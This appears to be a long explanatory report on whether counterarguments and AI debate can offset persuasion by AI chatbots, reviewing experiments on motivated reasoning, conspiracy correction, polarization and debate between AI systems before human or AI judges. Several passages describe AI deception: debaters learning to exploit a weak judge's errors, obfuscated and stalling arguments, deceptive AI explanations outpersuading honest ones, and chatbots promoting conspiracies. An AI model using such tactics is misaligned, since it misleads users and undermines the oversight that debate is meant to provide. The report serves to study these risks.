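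Asking for sources lets the user check a claim without relying on any assistant's judgement, but the assistant still chooses which sources to show. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, published an audit of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots.

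*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' opinions, even though the questions were neutral and the facts were correct. To notice this slant, a user would need to find out what the summary left out, which is easier with an independent account of the same events than with sources the assistant chose.

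## How people weigh arguments against their own view

People who ask for the other side and get a fair version of it may still dismiss it because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. If this tendency is strong enough, a good counterargument will leave their view unchanged or even strengthen it. The offset, *k*, would then be zero or negative, and easier access to counterarguments would not help.

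### Evidence that people resist

In the best-known experiment, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The students saw each study's results, then its methods and some criticisms, and rated it on scales from −8 to 8.

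Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Supporters gave the study favouring the death penalty an average convincingness rating of 1.4 and the study opposing it −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it, so the balanced evidence seemed to have increased their disagreement.

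*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) looked at what people do while they read opposing arguments. In two experiments, 262 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. The researchers asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others, which should have encouraged fairness.

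Students who had strong opinions or knew a lot about politics rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, and they spent 25% to 50% longer on the arguments against it. In a second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. They listed more thoughts about opposing arguments than about agreeable ones, and almost all of their thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people examine unwelcome arguments for longer, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker.

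Taber and Lodge also compared attitudes before and after the task. Among the third of students who knew most about politics, those who rated the affirmative action arguments ended up 27% more extreme on average. Students with weak views or little knowledge mostly did not become more extreme. This is a problem for the view that cheap access to counterarguments neutralizes AI persuasion harms, because people who know a lot about politics are probably also the most likely to ask a chatbot about politics.

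### How often counterarguments backfire

Taber and Lodge point out a weakness in the 1979 result. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students to estimate how much their own attitudes had changed, and several later experiments that measured attitudes before and after found no polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one, but not often. In both the 1979 study and Taber and Lodge's, all participants rated arguments from both sides, so neither study shows what effect the opposing arguments had on their own.

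In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) solved this by randomly choosing which evidence each person saw. They were looking for backlash, in which evidence for a conclusion moves people toward the opposite one. The table gives the results of their three experiments, using the corrected participant numbers for the second and third from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

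| Subject | Participants | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Charts from an invented study | Evidence against stricter laws made their supporters about 7 percentage points less likely to favour them; other effects were too small to distinguish from zero |
| Minimum wage | 1,169 | Two videos | Opponents, moderates and supporters all changed their preferred hourly wage in the direction of the videos, by $0.60 to $1.70 |
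| Death penalty | 686 | Two research reports modelled on those from 1979 | Belief in deterrence was about a point higher on a seven-point scale after two favourable reports than after two unfavourable ones, among supporters and opponents alike |

Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Their death penalty experiment also explains the older result. As in the older study, participants who read one report on each side rated the one they agreed with more highly, and they reported that their views had moved apart. But comparing randomly assigned groups showed no such movement. People can rate an unwelcome study lower and still be influenced by it.

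In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book based on many persuasion experiments, Coppock (2021) argues that an argument normally moves people on both sides of an issue in the same direction and by about the same amount. When supporters and opponents of immigration read an argument in its favour, for example, both become slightly more favourable, and they still disagree about as much as before.

These are averages, so a minority could still have reacted against the evidence. The participants also read fairly dry material and had no opponent to argue with. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might still divide people in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other.

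### The same evidence from different starting points

Judging an unwelcome study harshly can be reasonable. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a limit on new building will raise rents in her town, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that concludes rents will not rise, and both give it a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one does so 50% of the time.

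If the limit does raise rents, a study has a 30% chance of finding that it doesn't, the average of 10% for a sound study and 50% for a flawed one. If the limit doesn't raise rents, the chance of that finding is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies each person's odds that the limit raises rents by the ratio of these two chances, 3/7. Ana's odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, a probability of 63%. Ben's fall from 1:4 to 3:28, or about 10%.

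Their opinions of the study should change by the same rule. Given Ana's earlier beliefs, a sound study had only a 26% chance of finding no rise (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%), compared with 50% for a flawed one. She should now think there is a 34% chance that the study is sound (26 ÷ 76). For Ben, a sound study had a 74% chance, so his figure goes up to 60% (74 ÷ 124).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit raises rents, before reading | 80% | 20% |
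| Chance that the limit raises rents, after reading | 63% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 34% | 60% |

Two people who start with different beliefs, but have no preference about which answer is right, can both move toward the evidence, still disagree, and rate the same study very differently. A researcher who saw only their ratings might wrongly diagnose motivated reasoning. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised this objection to much of the research on politically motivated reasoning. Partisans differ in both what they already believe and what they want to believe, so an experiment that finds them judging evidence differently may not reveal which difference is responsible.

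If Ana marked the study down to 34% because of its conclusion and then used that lower figure to decide how far to change her mind, she would mistakenly count her existing belief twice and end up at 70% instead of 63%. Taber and Lodge accept that people may reasonably give weight to a carefully formed attitude, but they similarly argue that someone who distorts new information to fit that attitude can no longer learn from the world.

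Experiments can't easily show how many people make this mistake. Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian models can fit almost any pattern of results, even backlash, if people differ enough in how they interpret evidence. But the example shows that a partial offset can occur without bias. If a chatbot had raised Ana's estimate from 50% to 80% before she read the study, the study would undo 17 of those 30 points, and *k* would be about 0.56.

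### Facts and conspiracy beliefs

Belief in conspiracy theories is a harder test than views on the minimum wage, since many researchers thought that brief counterarguments could not durably change such beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and then had an AI model argue against it in conversation. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the effect was still there two months later.

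That left open what had changed people's minds. They might have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, enjoyed having a patient listener, or given in to the length of its replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

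| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Participants | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 333 | 10.9 |
| First | AI aims to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| First | AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| First | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| First | Rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
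| First | Participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| First | AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard | 336 | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message and no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 203 | 1.4 |

The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI did not use evidence and reasoned argument. It instead said that the theory was false and used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The short replies used about half as many words as the standard ones but dropped only a third of the claims, because the cuts were mostly to friendly remarks.

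The other features may still have mattered a little, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it is unclear which of these had the largest effect.

The results suggest that strong convictions reduce *k* but seldom bring it to zero. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the unrelated one among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than after an unrelated conversation. Belief fell about as much among people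 who had often heard counterarguments before as among people who had not, but it fell less among those who had found earlier counterarguments weak.

But most people remained believers. In the second experiment, the average rating after the standard conversation was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. About 23% of those who started on that side crossed to the other, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated conversation.

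Costello and colleagues did not vary whether the AI's facts were true. People who respond to evidence can also respond to false or selective evidence, and chatbots have persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to give them up. So willingness to listen makes correction possible, but it also helps people who make misleading arguments.

### Bringing opposed camps closer together

If opposed groups move in parallel, giving both the same argument will not bring them closer together. An AI can instead give each group the arguments it is missing. Walter (2025) tested this in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* with 811 Americans, on the question of US support for Ukraine. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from ending support to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win. The midpoint was keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded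 people who chose it. GPT-4o then had six minutes to move each person toward the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments chosen according to which side that person was on.

The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. The chatbot's moderating effect was still detectable a month later, although the vast majority of participants had not changed their answer.

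Walter compared the chatbot that gave counterarguments with one described as neutral, which was told to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. The comparison is therefore partly between counterargument and flattery, which may make the counterarguments look somewhat more effective than they were. However, the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among people who talked with the validating chatbot.

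In a second experiment, on immigration, participants either talked with the AI, talked with a person from the opposing side who could earn a $1 bonus for changing the participant's mind, or read the list of arguments given to the AI and the human persuaders. Opinions moved toward the middle in all three groups, most among those who read the list, though the differences between groups were not significant. There was no untreated group, so some of this movement might have happened anyway.

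A written reply may therefore have most of the effect of a conversation. In the conspiracy study, a single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, and in the UK political experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o had about two thirds. This supports the optimistic view, because reading a paragraph takes much less attention than a ten-minute chat.

Walter's chatbot reduced disagreement, but that doesn't mean it made people more accurate. The middle of the Ukraine scale was a convenient neutral point, but one camp may have been closer to the right policy than the middle was.

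### Receiving counterarguments or building them

Theories of persuasion suggest that arguments people produce themselves persuade them more deeply and lastingly. An assistant might therefore do better to make its user argue the other side than to supply the counterarguments itself. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches among 527 Republicans and Democrats in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Some argued for their own view on an issue such as postal voting while GPT-5.1 supplied the counterarguments. Others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. A group of 58 wrote essays without an AI.

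Receiving counterarguments worked better at first than arguing against one's own view. People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than those who argued against it, and the difference between their feelings about the two sides shrank by 0.21 more. This may be partly because people who argued against their own view had to listen to a fluent AI defending it. About 17% of them did not argue the assigned side at all. Arguing against one's own view worked better when the AI discussed the issue cooperatively than when it debated to win. An assistant that helped its user build the opposing case might therefore do better still, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

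Over the next two weeks the pattern partly reversed. People who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives. Those who had received counterarguments had warmer feelings at first, but these did not carry over to the next session, which covered a different issue. A third of the participants had dropped out by then, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only weak evidence that arguing against one's own view has a lasting benefit. Supplying the counterargument seems better for undoing a recent shift in opinion.

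### When people should not have yielded

In these experiments, moving toward the counterargument counts as success. Whether it should is much less clear in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, where Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan about two moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it toward one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The researchers then showed each participant an argument ChatGPT had written for the opposite answer to theirs.

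About a third of participants reversed their judgement in each dilemma.

| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant, but older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. People who found their first judgement difficult were also more likely to reverse it. Trust in AI made no measurable difference.

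Tamura and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without ChatGPT, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. The study also could not separate the effects of age from those of experience, since 84% of the younger adults had used a chatbot before, compared with only 12% of the older ones. Even so, ChatGPT moved people in both directions on the same question, so they could not have been yielding only to the better answer.

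A high *k* is therefore good only if the original persuasion was misleading. For example, a chatbot might correctly convince a hesitant 75-year-old that a vaccine is safe, and a second chatbot might then argue fluently against it. If the 75-year-old yields easily, they are worse off for having heard both sides.

### Rejection and avoidance

Most of these experiments tested long-held opinions, so they don't measure *k* directly. Someone an AI persuaded an hour ago has had less time to think of reasons to defend the new view, and the correction of newly induced conspiracy beliefs suggests that *k* can then be close to 1. For older and firmer beliefs, a good counterargument seems to have part of the effect it would have on people with no prior commitment. A negative *k* seems uncommon when the counterargument is good.

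The participants could hardly avoid the counterargument, because the researchers showed it to them and paid them to continue. When Taber and Lodge let students choose whose arguments to read, the most knowledgeable chose like-minded sources 70% to 75% of the time. Coppock suspects that opposed groups keep disagreeing mainly because they see different information and follow their own side's lead. If that is right, the larger obstacle is getting people to see the counterargument at all, since even a perfect one removes little of the total shift in opinion if few people see it.

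## Whether truth wins when two sides argue before a judge

Someone who hears both sides and weighs them carefully may still believe the wrong one. The optimistic argument is that the better-supported side will usually win. Opinion surveys can't test this because most of their questions have no agreed answer. Economists have worked out when competition between advocates should reveal the truth, and AI safety researchers have had AI systems argue before a judge over questions with known answers.

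### When competition brings out the evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who want to influence a decision and can supply evidence the listener can verify. A shrewd listener who knows the subject and what each party wants may not need competing parties. For a less shrewd or less informed listener, competition is not generally enough. But according to the summary of the result in *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), even an unsophisticated listener will make a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

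Suppose eight laboratories have tested a water filter. Five found that it removes lead and three found that it doesn't. The seller and a rival company each have all eight reports, and neither can forge one. The listener is naive and judges the filter by the share of favourable reports among those shown.

If only the seller speaks, the listener sees the five favourable reports and concludes that the filter passed every test. If the rival speaks too, it produces the other three, and the listener sees that the filter passed five tests out of eight. Neither company wants to give a balanced picture, but each has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. A shrewder listener who knew that there were eight tests, and that the seller would show any good result, would assume that the three missing reports were bad and would not need the rival.

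The listener won't learn about the three bad reports if the rival never obtained them, or if the listener leaves after hearing the seller. Nor will the listener learn a fact that both companies want to hide, such as that all such filters shed plastic into the water. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

If the listener can't tell a real report from an invented one, the seller will claim that the filter passed all eight tests and the rival will claim that it passed none, whatever the true number is. A listener who splits the difference will always settle on four and learn nothing about the filter. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for unverifiable claims that a speaker can make without effort or penalty.

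Chatbots' arguments fall between the two cases. A listener can check most of their factual claims in principle, but checking takes time, and listeners rarely notice the false ones. For someone who checks nothing, the arguments of two opposing chatbots are close to cheap talk.

A second advocate may not help even when nobody can forge evidence. The theoretical paper *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* considers experts who choose how much to invest in finding evidence that they can later hide. It concludes that a decision maker may prefer to consult just one biased expert even when another with the opposite bias is available.

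### Experiments with human experts

Boudreau and McCubbins tested competing experts on 324 students, who had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each maths problem. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two other students, acting as the experts, saw the correct answer and told the group which answer to pick. One expert earned money whenever a listener was right, and the other whenever a listener was wrong. The listeners knew this, but not which expert was which.

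Listeners did better when the two experts gave the same answer, because experts who agreed were nearly always telling the truth, although in theory the listeners should have ignored both. Across all problems, competition by itself tended not to make listeners more accurate than students who worked alone.

A $15 fine for lying raised the chance of a correct choice by 56%. A $1 fine made the experts about as truthful, although a successful liar could typically gain up to $5.50. Chatbots don't pay fines for lying to their users, so another version of the experiment is more relevant to AI. In that version, the experts could each give up to three reasons for their answer and respond to the other's reasons. The expert on the listeners' side always told the truth and the other always lied, and the listeners still did better than students working alone.

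Reasons can help because a listener can test them on the problem. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), hearing the two sides exchange reasons closed the gap between students with high and low maths scores. But listeners still did significantly worse on difficult problems than on easy ones.

A second expert may add very little if the experts can't give reasons. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, had students guess whether a hidden number was positive or negative. The advisers knew the number, wanted opposite guesses, and paid more for larger lies. Students guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one adviser and 26.0% of the time with two. When the two advisers' reports conflicted, students split almost evenly between the two guesses. Adding the second adviser also roughly doubled total spending on lies.

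### AI debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the systems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains the intuition that each debater can pick out a flaw in one part of the opponent's case, then a flaw in the defence of that part, and so on until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

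Irving and his colleagues wanted to make AI systems honest, not to protect the public from persuasion. But a judge in one of these debates is in much the same position as a voter who has heard from two campaigns' chatbots. Because the researchers know which side is right, they can check whether the judge chooses it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. But ordinary assistants are not normally assigned a wrong answer to defend, so consultancy makes a single AI look worse than it usually is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing debate with a consultant that doesn't have to argue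 for a falsehood. The usual version is a fair comparison for a campaign's or a scammer's chatbot, which argues for its side whether or not that side is true.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In the first experiments, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022, one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to short debates without full access to the information. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, where many errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

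Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters in the same arrangement. Two copies of a model read a science fiction story of several thousand words and argued for different answers to a question about it. They argued for three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round. A tool marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

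People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time after consultancy and 88% after debate, close to the 89% or more that the researchers expected from people who could read the story. AI judges were right 48% of the time with only the question and answers, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model draft up to 16 arguments and use the one a second model rated most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because optimisation helped consultants defending wrong answers more than it helped those defending right ones.

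To measure the truth advantage, the researchers gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones, using the Elo system from chess. Let *A* be the first rating minus the second. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the predicted chance that the judge picks the correct answer is:

**accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))**

With no truth advantage (*A* = 0), the judge is right half the time. The AI judges were right 76% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. *A* was larger when the debaters were more persuasive. This supports the optimist's view, since it suggests that the truth can win more often when persuaders on both sides improve.

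However, the design favors the debater arguing for the true answer. It meets almost every condition in the water filter example. Both debaters have all the evidence, the judge hears both, and neither can forge a quotation. The story also contains everything relevant to the question. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. If the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and the story mentions that the fuel was low, the honest debater can quote that line. The opponent can only quote lines that happen to suggest some other reason.

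Disputes about immigration or a new medicine have no such text. The evidence is spread over thousands of documents of uneven quality, and even an exact quotation may be wrong or misleading. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

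### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how AI affects people's judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, and had them judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Participants first judged each claim by themselves. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and judged the claim again. The debaters and consultant could cite reference sources.

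| Judges | Consultancy: accuracy before and after | Debate: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Among sceptics, its lead over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

For mainstream judges, adding a second AI helped mainly by stopping the first from creating new mistakes. Judges changed 36% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones after consultancy, but only 13% after debate. The second AI did almost nothing to correct existing mistakes, since judges corrected 42% of their initially wrong answers after consultancy and 43% after debate. For anyone worried about AI persuasion, preventing new mistakes is the more useful effect, and it does more than cancel out the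 first AI's influence.

The study had no group that answered twice without AI, so part of the improvement might have come from thinking about the claim again. Rethinking the claim would not explain why debate did better than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). About half the participants started with a correct general belief about their subject, and the rest with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

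The increase after debate is statistically reliable, but it started from a low base. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after. Guessing would have produced about 46, so the debate mostly moved judges from worse than chance to slightly better. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, which may have made the task noisier.

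The next table compares these results with those of Khan and colleagues. Where it gives two starting figures, the first is for the consultancy group.

| Experiment | What the debaters could draw on | Accuracy without AI | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from one story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
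| Carro and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Accuracy after debate is lower where the judge has less to check, as the theory predicts, but this is only a rough comparison because the questions, judges and models also differed. In all three experiments, people judged more accurately after hearing two AI systems than after hearing one, which reasonably supports the claim that truth has some advantage in an equal contest. On contested subjects the advantage is modest. Three in ten final judgements about COVID-19 were still wrong.

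Carro and colleagues also found that combining several people's verdicts and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

### Letting an AI judge

A user without time to follow a debate could ask an AI to judge it. When Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, it judged 78.5% of the claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

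More recent results are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably already knew most of the answers.

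These models were also far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so someone with a trustworthy assistant would have done better to ask it than to read two others arguing. But the user has to know that the assistant is trustworthy. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. If a company gave its assistant a false view, the company and its users probably could not rely on a debate to correct it.

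Debaters may also learn which misleading arguments persuade a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors. The same could happen with human judges if developers trained debaters on those judges' verdicts.

Debate may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts may therefore hold only while the judge can follow the argument.

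### Arguments too long to refute

A debater who knows the opponent is wrong may still be unable to show where. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a practical amount of computation. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020.

Suppose an AI defends an unsafe bridge design with a 1,000-step calculation that contains one error. An opponent with time to check only 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent can still object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound calculation, and the judge couldn't tell the two objections apart. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the AI making the argument doesn't need to know which step is wrong either.

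In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in which one AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true, so it can express doubt without finding the flaw. They show that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

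The bridge calculation shows why stability matters. If its 1,000 steps are independent and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole calculation has a 37% chance of being correct. If the estimator gives each step 99.99%, that chance rises to 90%. The verdict therefore changes with a difference in the estimates that is too small for anyone to judge reliably. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which proposes a newer protocol, notes that the prover-estimator method avoids obfuscated arguments only for problems that divide into sufficiently stable parts.

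A simpler false case can also win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses simple models of debate in which lying is the better strategy. In one, the honest debater has to establish every fact on a list, while the opponent only has to avoid confirming any of them. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 12 of its supports are sound. If the debate ends after the honest side has shown that six are, the judge still doesn't know whether the bridge is safe. A dishonest debater can also stall with plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

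AI persuaders already have a similar advantage, because explaining what is wrong with a false claim usually takes more words than making it. Word limits in the debate experiments kept both sides from overwhelming the judge with claims, but a campaign's chatbot has no such limit.

### From paid judges to ordinary users

The judges in these debates were not typical listeners. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find their 68 judges, who spent about 11 minutes on each claim and judged nearly nine debates each on average. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21 after a test. All the judges knew that the question was in dispute and that an AI might be arguing for a false answer. The debate format also gave them the opposing case, so they didn't have to look for it.

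A person at home who asks a chatbot about masks gets one answer and may not realise that anyone disputes it. Hearing the other side means opening another conversation, and even a small deterrent can stop many people from listening. Boudreau and McCubbins mention a 2006 experiment in which McCubbins and Daniel Rodriguez let people receive information from others before making a decision. When listening was free, 97% chose to do so. A small charge reduced the share to 50%, and a larger one to 4%.

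Users who do check may also do it badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes checks that pass a false claim even when the user carries them out properly from checks that the user carries out incorrectly. If the first failure happens 30% of the time and the second 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and three independent checks at most about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Based on the UK experiments, a conversation with the strongest persuader contains an estimated 22 or so claims. Checking each one three times would take 66 checks, which hardly anyone would do.

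The COVID-19 results suggest roughly how much a second AI would help if it reached only some listeners. Among mainstream judges, 36% of initially correct answers became wrong after one AI argued, compared with 13% after two AIs argued. If one listener in ten heard both AIs and the rest heard only one, about 34% of initially correct answers would still become wrong.

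## Whether a single AI persuader does better with the truth

Most people who talk with a persuasive AI hear no opposing side, so the modest advantage that truth had in two-sided debates may not help them. They would be protected if a false case were less persuasive than a true one even when nobody rebutted it.

There are good reasons to expect a single AI persuader to do better with the truth. The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to scrutinise what others tell them and are less gullible than commonly thought. True claims also tend to have more evidence behind them, and someone defending a false claim is more likely to slip into a contradiction. But a deceiver can invent whatever evidence is most convincing. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also points out that an AI faces none of the social or emotional pressure that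 makes a person hesitate to defend a bad position.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people rate headlines and trivia before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote for false verdicts persuaded people more than those it wrote for true ones. One example suggests that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive because they were more specific. For an invented headline about Planned Parenthood, the honest explanation said only that the organisation had announced no such event, while the deceptive one described a national bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. But people found explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't logically support the verdict. One of the paper's printed examples is also mislabelled, since it counts as deceptive the true statement that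 aeroplane black boxes are bright orange.

### Arguing for and against conspiracies

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test. It is the revised version of the study in which corrective conversations reversed newly induced conspiracy beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false, so the AI's position was usually correct when it argued against a theory.

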